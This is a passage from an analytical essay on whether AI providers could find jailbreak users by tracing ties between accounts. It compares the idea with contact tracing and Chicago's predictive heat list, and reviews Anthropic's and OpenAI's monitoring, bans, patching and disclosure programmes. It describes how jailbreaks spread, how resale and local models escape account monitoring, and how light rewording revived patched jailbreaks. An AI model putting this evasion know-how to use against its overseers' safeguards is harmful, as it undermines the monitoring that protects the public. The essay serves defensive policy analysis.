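If the seller sells the text of a prompt, buyers paste it into their own accounts. The provider can see those accounts, but the sale took place on Telegram, and the seller may not have an account with the provider. If the seller sells access, buyers type into the seller's website, which sends their requests on to the model. These buyers may never have had accounts with the provider, in which case a random draw of accounts can't select them and they can't lead anyone to the seller. The provider would see only the account or accounts that the seller uses, full of requests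 from strangers. The volume and variety of those requests ought to make such an account look odd, and a provider could notice that without knowing the account's ties to others.

Flashpoint reports that more criminals now run openly available AI tools on their own machines. They do not need an account with a provider to do this, so no method of choosing which accounts to monitor will detect it.

### Differences from an infection

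Someone with flu infects perhaps a few dozen people at most before recovering. A single post can supply thousands of people with a jailbreak prompt for years, and the prompt works as well as it ever did until the provider patches the model. The voting website that Piet and colleagues used is no longer maintained, but they recovered its contents from the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages.

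People can copy a jailbreak without meeting, so no equivalent of Singapore's bus records could show who might pass one to whom. Two people who use the same jailbreak may have no connection beyond using the same search engine. If a provider links accounts that contain the same wording, many of the links will join strangers who read the same page, and the apparent hubs may just be people who try a lot of public prompts.

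People can also choose whom to share a prompt with. The Discord members who asked others not to repost were deliberately making prompts less likely to spread, but only to outsiders. The 2003 model of acquaintance immunisation doesn't account for this, because it assumes that a disease has the same chance of crossing every tie, which is a reasonable simplification for a virus. A well-connected person who expects to be watched may share with two trusted friends, so the number of people they know would be a poor guide to how much they spread.

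Finally, prompts change as they spread. Viruses also mutate, but by accident, whereas people change a jailbreak because it has stopped working or because they think they can improve it. *Do Anything Now* reports that an update to ChatGPT in November 2023 defeated most of the jailbreaks tested, but that fairly light rewording restored much of the success of the best ones. The tenth user of a prompt may therefore have a different version from the first, so a search for identical wording would miss real ties between users as well as finding false ones.

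Jailbreaks can also spread faster than most diseases, although it is hard to say how much faster. The 23-day lag from 2023 measures how long prompts took to appear on a certain kind of website, not how long they took to pass from one person to another. ZeroFox found a Russian-language persona on a dark web forum discussing Anthropic's Fable 5 on 10 June 2026, the day after its release. This shows how soon interest in a new model can begin, but not how soon a working jailbreak follows.

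### Measuring how much of the spread is personal

In the public page example, 10% of users got the jailbreak from another person, and the reproduction number was 0.1. The two figures match because each successful exchange adds exactly one user who got the jailbreak from another person. Once a jailbreak has stopped spreading, the share of its users who got it this way therefore equals the average number of new users each user passed it to. A provider that could measure this share would learn how much person-to-person spread the acquaintance rule could act on.

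The cheapest way to measure how jailbreaks spread would be to survey people who have used one, asking whether they wrote it, found it on a public page, bought it, or got it from somebody they know. Some would lie or forget, but people have less reason to lie in an anonymous survey than in a provider's own enquiry. The survey would also include people who wrote their own jailbreaks, whom the studies of public posts miss.

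A provider could get firmer evidence from its own records. For each jailbreak in a confirmed sample, it could compare when each account first used the prompt with when the text first appeared in public. Anyone who used it earlier must have written it, bought it or got it privately. If many unrelated accounts started using it within hours of a public post, most of them probably copied the post.

The small changes people make to jailbreak prompts would help trace how the prompts spread. If Ema replaces a sentence before sending a jailbreak to Ana, everyone who gets it from Ana will probably have the new sentence too. Biologists use mutations in this way to work out which patients infected which. Two accounts that share a change nobody has posted publicly are likely to have a private source in common, although that source could as easily be a seller as a friend.

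The provider could also check whether one account uses new jailbreaks before a suspected contact more often than chance would explain, using the shuffling test that Garcia-Herranz and colleagues applied to hashtags.

Outsiders can't currently do any of this, because public collections of posts don't record who read them and collections of conversations don't show where a prompt came from. Piet and colleagues say that tests on providers' own traffic would be the most accurate, but that data privacy restrictions make them infeasible. However, a provider already holds that traffic, so it could examine a few dozen jailbreaks it has already confirmed and publish only the percentage of users who seem to have got them from another user.

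## How Anthropic and OpenAI monitor accounts

A provider that adopted the acquaintance rule would have to fit it into its existing monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both publish outlines of their monitoring, and the two are similar. Software screens messages as they arrive, and other software reviews stored activity. People examine some of what the software flags. The company may then warn or ban the user, who can appeal. Both companies already follow links from one account to others.

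### Screening messages as they arrive

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, gives the fullest description of the design. AI Safety Level 3 is Anthropic's name for its stricter precautions for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons. Classifiers, here language models trained to recognise dangerous content, check both the user's messages and the model's replies and block anything that would help someone make them.

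Anthropic can run several classifiers at once, each detecting a different kind of harm. Together they must process trillions of tokens, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). If a classifier flags a likely request for spam or malware, the company can add instructions that steer the model's reply, and in a few cases it stops the reply. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists similar tools, including classifiers, blocklists and reasoning models.

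A flag from these systems is often weak evidence of misuse. For Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, Anthropic set its cybersecurity classifiers to block many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, as a safety margin. A provider that looked up the contacts of flagged accounts would therefore start with many security engineers doing legitimate work.

### Looking back over stored activity

Classifiers that run on stored conversations can be larger and more accurate because no user is waiting for a reply. According to Anthropic's safeguards report, the company runs these classifiers to find jailbreaks that people are actually using. It also has software that summarises each interaction and analyses the summaries together, which can reveal misuse by an account whose messages look harmless individually.

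Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Somebody might ask about the weaknesses in a company's software, then in a later conversation ask about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation could come from a student, but the two together might point to a planned attack.

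The acquaintance rule would belong at this stage, because a provider can compare accounts only with records it has kept.

### Who gets to read a conversation

At OpenAI, trained staff assess a flagged account or conversation by looking at the surrounding messages and at behaviour over time. They may dismiss the flag, act on it or pass it on. A small subset of cases that suggest serious real-world harm gets a more thorough investigation. Of the steps either company describes, this is the closest to deep review. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others.

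Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) sets out who may read business customers' conversations with the company's most capable models. By default, no employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can gain access, for example when automatic systems have flagged something, and a log they cannot alter records each time they do.

Both companies describe a process in which an account is normally flagged before anyone reviews it. Under the acquaintance rule, reviewers would look at accounts whether or not they had been flagged. Anthropic mentions flagging only as an example of a reason for access, so its policy may not strictly rule this out. But reading an unflagged customer's conversations because of whom they know would differ greatly from what either company tells its customers.

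A provider could avoid that by using ties only to order the queue of flagged accounts. If two accounts look equally suspicious, the reviewer could start with the better-connected one. Nobody would lose more privacy than they do now, but the provider would miss every well-connected user whom the classifiers hadn't flagged.

### Bans, appeals and an eightfold rise

Both companies can warn users or close their accounts. OpenAI says it may also ban a violator's other accounts and try to stop that person from opening new ones. *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (Business Today, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun asking some users for a government ID and a live selfie when their activity suggests fraud or abuse. These checks would help deal with people who hold several accounts, but Anthropic says they apply to a small number of cases.

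Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. The number had fallen earlier, from 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) to 690,000 in the first half of 2025, according to Anthropic's next update.

Anthropic doesn't explain the jump. Growth is an obvious possible explanation, since the company's quarterly revenue also rose about eightfold, from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). However, existing customers may have spent more, in which case the number of accounts would have grown more slowly than revenue.

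Another possibility is that Anthropic is now banning people for more reasons. In 2025 its page on bans mentioned only breaches of the usage policy. The current page also mentions the terms of service and the rules on which countries may use Claude. But this longer list was already on the page when it gave the figure of 1.45 million, so it can't by itself explain the change after that.

Anthropic may have enforced the country rules more strictly, though. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic reportedly moves tightens rules after Chinese firms bypass Claude ban* describes a campaign against services that relay requests from China through overseas accounts. Some of these services run sprawling networks of fraudulent accounts, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Such networks could greatly inflate the total number of bans, since an operator who lost and replaced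 1,000 accounts every week would add 26,000 bans in half a year.

Some mixture of these causes seems likely, but people outside the company can't work out the proportions from the published figures. They also can't tell how many of the 11.4 million were related to jailbreaks, which could be a small minority.

Users appealed 398,000 times in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. The appeal rate barely changed from the previous half-year (3.5 per 100 bans, compared with 3.6), but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3.3% to 10.6%. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, become more willing to admit them, or banned more of the kinds of users who have good grounds for appeal. Neither percentage measures how often bans are mistaken, because most banned users don't appeal. Some know they broke the rules, and others presumably open a new account or use a different chatbot.

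These figures don't measure how much deep review Anthropic does. They include bans made by software alone and omit accounts that a reviewer read closely and then cleared. But very few bans probably followed a deep review, because at half an hour each, 11.4 million reviews in six months would take 5,700 full-time reviewers. The appeals alone would take about 200 reviewers, twice the whole staff of the hypothetical provider described earlier, so appeals may use up the review budget of a provider that bans more people automatically.

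### From one account to a cluster

Anthropic and OpenAI often report banning clusters of related accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one such cluster, used to run a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. OpenAI calls the scheme Operation Date Bait and thinks it very likely ran from Cambodia. The company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts and one customer who used its API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model.

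The scammers used ChatGPT to write adverts for a dating and escort service called Klub Romantis. They paid to show these on social media to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The adverts linked to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which offered a menu of women and relationships and then sent each man to Telegram. There, human scammers using ChatGPT worked alongside automated personas that ran through the API.

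The personas steered the men to fake dating platforms, where a "mentor" pressed them to complete tasks that each required a larger payment than the last. Finally, the scammers invented a fee, such as a compensation settlement, to collect one more large sum. They called this the "kill", and blocked each man once he had paid all he could.

They also used ChatGPT for ordinary office work. It translated messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, tracked the performance of a Lead Generation department and a Reception Team, and produced daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to them and how much money to aim to take. A few users identified themselves as scam workers, for example by giving "scammer" as their occupation when they asked for tax advice.

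OpenAI doesn't say how it connected the accounts, but records like these would make it fairly easy. A report that lists the staff assigned to each victim identifies other people involved, much as a patient does by naming a friend to a nurse. If an unusual name such as Klub Romantis appeared in two accounts, it would also be stronger evidence of a connection than any general similarity in the users' requests.

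This method resembles contact tracing, and identifying hubs adds little to it. The supervisors probably had the most ties, since they exchanged translated messages with many workers, but OpenAI had no reason to stop at them when everyone was working on the same fraud.

The harm the bans prevented is harder to estimate. The scammers' own messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify these figures, and the scammers may have exaggerated to impress their supervisors.

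### One operator or many separate users

In Operation Date Bait, a tie between two accounts was evidence against both of them, but a tie between two people who swap jailbreaks is much weaker evidence. Farid might write a jailbreak out of curiosity and Ema might use it for a gory novel, while Dev uses it for fraud. Their ties help to predict who will receive the next prompt, but are little help in predicting what anyone will do with it. If a provider treated all three as a single operation, it would ban Ema for writing her novel as well as Dev for fraud.

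Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several clusters of activity by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it. The affiliates had their own tools and ways of working, but Anthropic concluded from their approaches and objectives that they belonged to the same operation. The report doesn't say whether they taught one another to get round Claude's safeguards. People can also work in similar ways because they have a common employer or have read the same guide.

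In the same case, an attacker spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with an API key stolen from one victim. An API key works like a password, so the records would have shown all of this activity as the victim's own. A program that looked for hubs by counting each account's ties would have attributed the attacker's ties to an innocent company.

Organised criminals can also teach one another. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help them design explosives and plan attacks. A provider that identified one member would have reason to look for that person's contacts, who might share both the jailbreaks and the purpose, but this too would be a kind of contact tracing.

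### Ties that a provider can see

Neither company publishes a full list of the traces it uses to connect accounts. One published example is metadata, the technical details that accompany each request. Anthropic accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of using Claude's answers to train its own models. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reports that Anthropic identified Moonshot partly because the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

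The table gives a rough assessment of some traces that a provider might hold. The last column matters most for the acquaintance rule.

| What two accounts have in common | Likely explanation | Evidence of a sharing tie |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | One person, family or employer | Weak |
| Network address | One home, office or university | Weak |
| Workspace | Colleagues | Weak, unless they work on prompts together |
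| A conversation that one shares and the other opens | One user showed it to the other, or posted the link publicly | Strong if few people opened it |
| Nearly identical unusual prompts | A common source, which may be a friend, a seller or a web page | Moderate if the wording isn't public |

The traces that are easiest to collect mostly show which accounts share an operator, a home or an office. They help to find a banned user's other accounts, but are much less useful for finding out who taught whom.

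Shared conversations are the best evidence of a tie between users because one user has to choose to show something to others. They are also one of the few cases in which a provider can cut a sharing tie directly. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists disabling the sharing of specific content as a possible sanction. However, users can still copy the text into a chat group, where the provider can't see the tie.

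### Conversations that a provider cannot see

Most of the known sharing happens on other companies' platforms, such as Discord and Telegram. Anthropic says it monitors social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums, and compares what it learns with its own data. This may reveal the text of a jailbreak without revealing which Claude account belongs to the person who posted it under a pseudonym. Private groups are harder to observe.

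Some businesses have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or the model's replies. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required most of these customers to accept 30 days of storage if they want to use its most capable models. The older terms still apply to its other models. The change doesn't affect consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

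Thirty days of records is long enough to notice an attack that lasts a week, but rather short for mapping who shares prompts with whom. The jailbreak families in *Do Anything Now* circulated for more than thirty days on average. If jailbreaks spread at that pace among business users, the record of the first exchange would often be gone before the last user got the prompt.

Many companies in regulated industries objected to the storage requirement. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September 2026, offers a compromise in which customers can keep the stored activity in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this activity for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen passwords or keys. It sends any flags directly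 to the customer, whose staff decide what to do, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations.

The company developed the system with more than 100 customers and planned to make it broadly available in the autumn. The system is free, but customers pay for their own storage. Until it is ready for them, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention. Axios reports that OpenAI has taken a similar approach, with a system meant to detect risks over time without giving OpenAI access to sensitive customer data.

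These arrangements would complicate any rule that follows ties between users. Anthropic says it stores activity to compare it across time and accounts, but it doesn't say in the announcement whether its software can compare one customer's activity with another's. If it can't, and an employee of a bank passes a prompt to a friend at a telephone company, the records are split between the two companies' clouds. The review budget is also split into many separate budgets. The bank's reviewers can look at their own employee's activity, but they have no right to read the friend's conversations and no reason to know that the friend exists.

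This may not matter much for jailbreaks, because people have good reasons not to trade them from a monitored work account. Sharing is more likely among consumer accounts, and the provider still holds the records for those.

### Patching a jailbreak for everyone

A patch for a jailbreak works regardless of where users' data are stored. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report describes a quick way to make one. Engineers take a newly reported jailbreak, ask language models to write many variations on it, and train a new classifier on them. Training on variations should help against the light rewording that made many jailbreaks work again in 2023.

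Anthropic tested the method on about 16,000 prompts that testers had written to attack an earlier version of its classifiers. It split them by date and trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half. The success rate of attacks from the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, but deploying it could take days.

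The patch raised the share of harmless questions that the system wrongly blocked from 17.9% to 21.5% on some question sets, including one on advanced biology. The test was also fairly easy, because both halves came from the same exercise and probably contained similar tricks. Anthropic expects some attacks to get past such patches entirely and require new kinds of defence, which could take weeks or months to build.

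Even so, banning users can hardly match patching the jailbreak. Cutting the attack success rate from 11% to 0.53% removes about 95% of successful attacks. A provider needs to see the prompt only once to write a patch, but if every user of a jailbreak were equally active, it would have to close 95% of their accounts, and keep them closed, to achieve the same reduction through bans.

To learn of new jailbreaks, Anthropic in 2025 paid between $1,500 and $26,000 to testers who reported a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most questions within a dangerous subject. It also hired companies to watch public forums and black markets. It forecast that effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for these weapons would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The forecast didn't cover jailbreaks that stay private.

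Ties between users might matter most for jailbreaks that people share privately. According to the safeguards report, a person who gets an effective jailbreak from someone else, for example on a black market, is unlikely to get lasting help with a weapon from it. For the help to last, everyone who had the jailbreak would have to keep quiet and Anthropic would have to remain unaware of it.

Suppose each person who has a jailbreak has a 1% chance of giving it away, by posting it, claiming a reward or triggering a classifier. With 300 people, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. With ten people, it is about 10%. So widely shared jailbreaks tend to come to light on their own, and those that stay hidden belong to small groups. But a small group has few ties, so a random user's contact is very unlikely to be in it. The acquaintance rule would therefore be least useful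 for these hidden jailbreaks, which are the ones a provider most needs help finding.

Finding the people who write jailbreaks would be more valuable. In a public test of an earlier system that guarded information about chemical weapons, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four got answers to all eight, after an average of about 50 hours' work. If so few people can write a universal jailbreak for a well-guarded model, nearly everyone else who has one must have got it from them, directly or indirectly. Someone who spends 50 hours attacking a classifier is likely to trigger it many times, so a provider may find jailbreak writers more easily through the writers' own activity than through their contacts.

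### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Providers also have to decide which jailbreaks to deal with first. In 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below it.

The level depends on the sum of four scores. Capability gain measures how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, and if this score is zero, the jailbreak is automatically CJS-0. Breadth measures how many different tasks it works on. Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. Anthropic can raise the level, for example if no patch will be available soon, but cannot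 lower it.

The scale has no separate score for how easily a jailbreak can be shared. The closest is discoverability, which is highest for a jailbreak that is already public and may be zero for one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential. But discoverability measures how available a jailbreak is now, not how easily it would spread. For example, two small groups might each have a secret jailbreak, one a single sentence and the other a long procedure that needs constant adjustment. Both could get the same discoverability score, although the sentence would spread much faster if it leaked. Their scores for ease of weaponisation would probably differ, since an unskilled person can use the sentence, so the scale indirectly captures part of the difference.

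A forecast of how far a jailbreak will spread would help a provider decide which accounts to review. A secret jailbreak shared by a group of ten is more urgent if the group includes a popular forum moderator. The draft scale doesn't consider who has the jailbreak, though Anthropic could do so when it decides whether to raise the level.

### Reports from outsiders

Outside reports can alert a provider to a jailbreak without the provider having to find it in its own traffic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that most companies make reporting needlessly difficult. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. They write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers that offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks, and that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes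 for reporting security flaws.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address with evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Google has responded to calls for a reporting programme by saying that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, and it points users to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, noting that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Anthropic's results with rapid patching support their argument, at least for attacks that resemble known ones.

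Barton-Cooper and Gleave also criticise OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both programmes require people to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a severity grade based on criteria they can't see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that some secrecy is necessary, since publishing a jailbreak before it is patched could help attackers. But they object that the agreements still apply after the problem is fixed, and may prevent a researcher from warning other companies whose models have the same weakness. Some researchers refuse to sign, and instead publish their jailbreaks on X, where everyone can see them immediately.

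Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, but the programme doesn't pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want every developer to offer a similar programme for all serious harms, and eventually an independent organisation that would receive reports, grade them and pass them to every affected company.

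Open channels matter especially for jailbreaks that users share, because far more people receive a jailbreak than write one. If a programme admits only selected experts, an ordinary member of a chat group who sees a worrying prompt can't report it there. That person has the text and may know who supplied it, which is more than a provider could learn from most of the accounts it reviews.

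## Chicago's use of arrest networks to choose whom to watch

The Chicago Police Department used its Strategic Subject List, which officers nicknamed the heat list, to try to identify people likely to shoot someone or be shot, so that it could intervene first. It chose people partly by their ties to others, and outside researchers evaluated the result. Nobody has published a test of choosing AI accounts by their ties.

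### The 2013 pilot

The idea came from the sociologist Andrew Papachristos, whose research linked people's risk of violence to the people they associated with. A team at the Illinois Institute of Technology turned it into a model for the police. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, who evaluated the pilot for the research organisation RAND, explain in *Predictions put into practice* (2016) how the first version worked.

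The model counted two kinds of link to homicide victims. A person had a first-degree link if police had arrested them together with someone who later became a victim, and a second-degree link if police had arrested them and the victim, on separate occasions, with the same third person. Suppose the ties in the earlier group of six are joint arrests and someone murders Farid. Ema then has a first-degree link, Ana has a second-degree link, and Ben, Chloe and Dev have none. The model added up each person's links over five years, giving recent ones more weight, and turned the totals into a risk score.

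Chicago's method looked for people close to known victims, much as contact tracing does. Unlike the acquaintance rule, it needed a map of who was connected to whom, which the police already had in arrest records covering about 873,000 people. Its first version did resemble the rule in selecting people for whom they knew and ignoring what they had done.

On 26 March 2013 the department put 426 people on the list. It had planned to take the 20 highest scorers in each police district, plus everyone whose score reached the maximum, but headquarters staff made changes based on their own intelligence.

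District commanders had to act on the list without specific instructions. In seven of the 22 districts, they sent officers to find the listed people, usually at home. In ten, they told officers to make contact if they happened to notice someone on the list, and the other five did some of both. Only one district offered formal help, through visits by the commander or her deputy and a non-profit organisation. Saunders and colleagues observed 48 presentations at the department's management meetings, and in two thirds of them nobody mentioned the list.

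The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021) reports that in mid-2013 police officers and a social worker visited Robert McDaniel at home. He had been arrested for marijuana offences and street gambling, but had nothing violent on his record. They told him that his ties to people involved in shootings put him at risk of shooting someone or being shot. They offered to help him find work and warned him that the police would be watching. McDaniel says that officers then followed him around, that neighbours took him for an informer, and that someone eventually shot him in the knee because of it. The Verge could not confirm the shooting from police records, and the police department declined to comment on his case.

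### What the RAND evaluation found

The department was unwilling to list a random half of the eligible people, which would have been the best test, so Saunders and colleagues compared the listed people with 17,754 others who had at least one link to a homicide victim. Some of these others had risk scores as high as those of listed people but were left off because of the district quotas and the changes at headquarters. The researchers gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, arrests, earlier police contact and risk score. After weighting, the comparison group provided about as much information as a sample of 273 people. The listed people still had higher risk scores on average, so the analysis adjusted for the difference.

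The researchers found no significant difference in how likely the two groups were to be shot or killed over the following year. The city had about four fewer homicides a month after the list came out, but the fall had begun earlier. The researchers found a similar drop when they repeated the analysis with a start date several months before the real one.

Listed people were, however, 2.88 times as likely as the matched group to be arrested for a shooting. This estimate rests on nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group, and the published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 6.7. It was the only significant result among the five outcomes tested, so chance may have played some part.

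The department's explanation was that officers looked at people on the list as possible suspects after a shooting. Another possibility is that being listed led people to shoot others. Saunders and colleagues thought this unlikely but could not rule it out, partly because four of the nine arrests had no recorded date for the shooting.

*Predictions put into practice* compares people on the list with similar people who weren't on it, which measures the effect of being listed. This comparison can't show whether both groups were in more danger than everyone else, so it doesn't assess how accurate the model was. Later writers sometimes cite the paper as if it did. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), for example, reports that the list predicted arrests rather than involvement in gun violence.

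They were, in fact. Three of the city's 405 homicide victims that year were on the list. If the police had picked 426 people at random from their arrest records, the expected number of victims among them would have been

426 × 320 ÷ 873,000 ≈ 0.16,

since 320 of the victims had such a record. The list therefore did about 19 times better than chance, as far as anyone can tell from three deaths. It also missed more than 99% of the victims, and 423 of the 426 people on it survived the year. Listing everybody with a link would have caught only about 67 of the 405, because most victims had no link at all. An AI provider looking for a rare kind of misuse on a small budget could easily end up with similar figures, even if ties do say something about risk.

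### The department's reply and the later versions

In *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016), the Chicago Police Department accepted that the pilot had not shown a benefit in its first few months. It objected that RAND had studied an outdated first version, and said that version 5, then in use, was more than three times as accurate. Instead of links to homicide victims, the newer version used a person's own recent history, such as how often they had been shot or attacked, or arrested for violence or weapons offences. The department said that no version had used race, gender or neighbourhood.

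The department also defended its use of the scores. By then, police in every district were visiting people at home, together with community members and social services. They told each person that he was in danger of being killed or of spending his life in prison, that his community wanted to support him, and that help was available.

There is some evidence that visits of this kind reduce crime. National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024) records a workshop at which Thomas Abt described a review of focused deterrence, in which police and community groups offer high-risk people a choice between help and closer attention from the law. Of 24 studies, 19 found noteworthy reductions in crime. But Saunders and colleagues point out that programmes in earlier research on this approach found people through the knowledge of police and residents, not through a predictive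 model; their success therefore supports the visits more than the list.

The developers reported that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That rate is much higher than three deaths among 426 people, but it covers a longer period and counts more than deaths. If it includes arrests, the police may also have raised it by looking at high scorers first.

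According to *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (Hollywood, 2024), the last version of the model, which the department renamed the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, used ties between people again. It adjusted the scores of people with many joint arrests so that those arrested together had similar scores, which meant one person's history could raise another's score.

### The inspector general's findings

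The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reviewed the last two versions and found the scores unreliable. The department had not updated them between August 2016 and January 2019, although gun violence often follows a recent quarrel. Neither the department nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5.

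By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score. Anyone arrested in the four years before the calculation, even for a minor offence, received one, but a gunshot victim with no arrests did not. Many officers misunderstood what a score meant. One commander estimated that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but only 16% were confirmed gang members in the department's own data.

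All sworn officers could look up the scores, whether or not their work required it. Senior staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access, but the county sheriff's office did, and prosecutors sometimes received scores. Commanders could use a score to help decide whom to put forward for tougher prosecution. Someone who had received a home visit because of a score could face harsher charges if police arrested them again, even if their earlier arrests had never led to a conviction.

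### Scrutiny by association

Hollywood argues that much of the public fear was unnecessary because the models mainly predicted who would be a victim. However, a commander told The Verge in 2014, "If you end up on that list, there's a reason you're there." As designed, the pilot resembled vaccination, in that it found people whose contacts put them in danger so that somebody could help them. But most districts offered no help, and officers who wanted to solve a shooting had a list of names they could consult.

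Watching someone, unlike vaccinating them, benefits only other people. Placing a burden on someone for the sake of others normally requires a reason that concerns that person, such as their consent or evidence of wrongdoing. Knowing Dev gives little reason of this kind, because it is mainly a fact about Dev. McDaniel, for example, had lived in the same house since he was six and could hardly have avoided knowing the people around him.

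Choosing people by their ties also puts the burden of review on the same people repeatedly. In the group of six, the acquaintance rule picks Ana 58% of the time and Ben, whom only Ana can name, about 4% of the time. Ana would face 14 times as many reviews as Ben even if neither had misused the model. In Chicago the ties came from arrests, so people in heavily policed neighbourhoods had more recorded ties. A provider that started from flagged accounts would have a similar problem, since the security engineers who own some of those accounts tend to know one another.

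The best reply is that random review also burdens innocent people, and with even less reason. If a rule based on ties finds more misuse per review, the provider can find as much misuse while reading fewer innocent people's conversations. That would be a good argument for the rule, but it wouldn't settle how to share the burden. People accept random bag searches partly because being searched implies nothing about them, and because the next search will probably fall on someone else.

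A second reply is that a provider need not treat a named contact as a suspect. A doctor who traces a patient's contacts accuses nobody, and a reviewer could likewise examine an account without presuming that its owner has done wrong. That is possible, but in Chicago, calling people potential victims did not stop others from treating them as suspects, so the provider would need rules against treating contacts that way.

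### Safeguards

The most important rule would be that a tie alone never leads to a penalty. The provider could use ties to choose which accounts to review, but a warning or suspension would need evidence from the account itself, judged by the same standard as anyone else's. The provider could also hide from reviewers whether an account was selected through a tie or at random, at least until they had decided.

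Records of ties should expire. Chicago's system kept people's scores even when police had not arrested them again within four years. Once a review finds nothing, a provider could immediately delete the record that one account led to another and keep only the date of the review, so that the same person doesn't come up again the next month. A review that finds nothing should not count against the account. In a Los Angeles programme that Andrew Ferguson described at the National Academies workshop, people gained a point for each police contact, and officers sought out those with the most points, so those people gained still more.

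Appeals are harder to arrange. Karen Sheley of the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois complained, in Star-Advertiser's *Armed with data, Chicago police try to predict who may shoot*, that people had no way to challenge being on the list. AI users can appeal a ban, sometimes successfully, but they can't appeal a review they don't know about. Telling them afterwards would let innocent users appeal, but it would also alert the guilty ones that they had been reviewed. Having an outside auditor check a sample of reviews might be a reasonable compromise.

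Finally, the provider could choose a fixed share of accounts at random. If the hypothetical provider with 400,000 reviews a year used a tenth of them on random accounts, and one account in 1,000 was being misused, it would expect to find 40 cases, give or take about 12. It could then see whether following ties finds misuse more often than random selection. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, whose argument appears in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that when police concentrate on some people, crime may fall among them but grow among those watched less. Random selection helps with this problem because jailbreak users who avoided having many contacts would still face some chance of a review.

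### Police contact and account review

The comparison with Chicago is weakest on the severity of the harm, which is usually much smaller for chatbot users. A police visit can end in an arrest or violence, and McDaniel's neighbours saw the officers at his door. A user whose account passes a review will probably never know about it, and one who loses an account can often switch to another chatbot. The harm still isn't trivial, because people tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and a provider may pass what it reads to the police.

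A reviewer can also check a suspicion by reading the account's conversations, where misuse of an AI model leaves a record. Half an hour's reading may be enough to clear an account, provided that the user hasn't moved the misuse elsewhere. Chicago's officers had no equivalent check, because the list predicted what someone might do over the following months, and watching a person could not prove that they would never shoot anyone.

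The provider is worse placed in other respects. Police knew whom they had arrested together, while a provider often has to guess at ties and may read a stranger's conversations. It would also do this on a far larger scale. The pilot listed 426 people, about as many as the hypothetical provider's 100 reviewers review in a little over two hours.

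## One review budget spent under five selection rules

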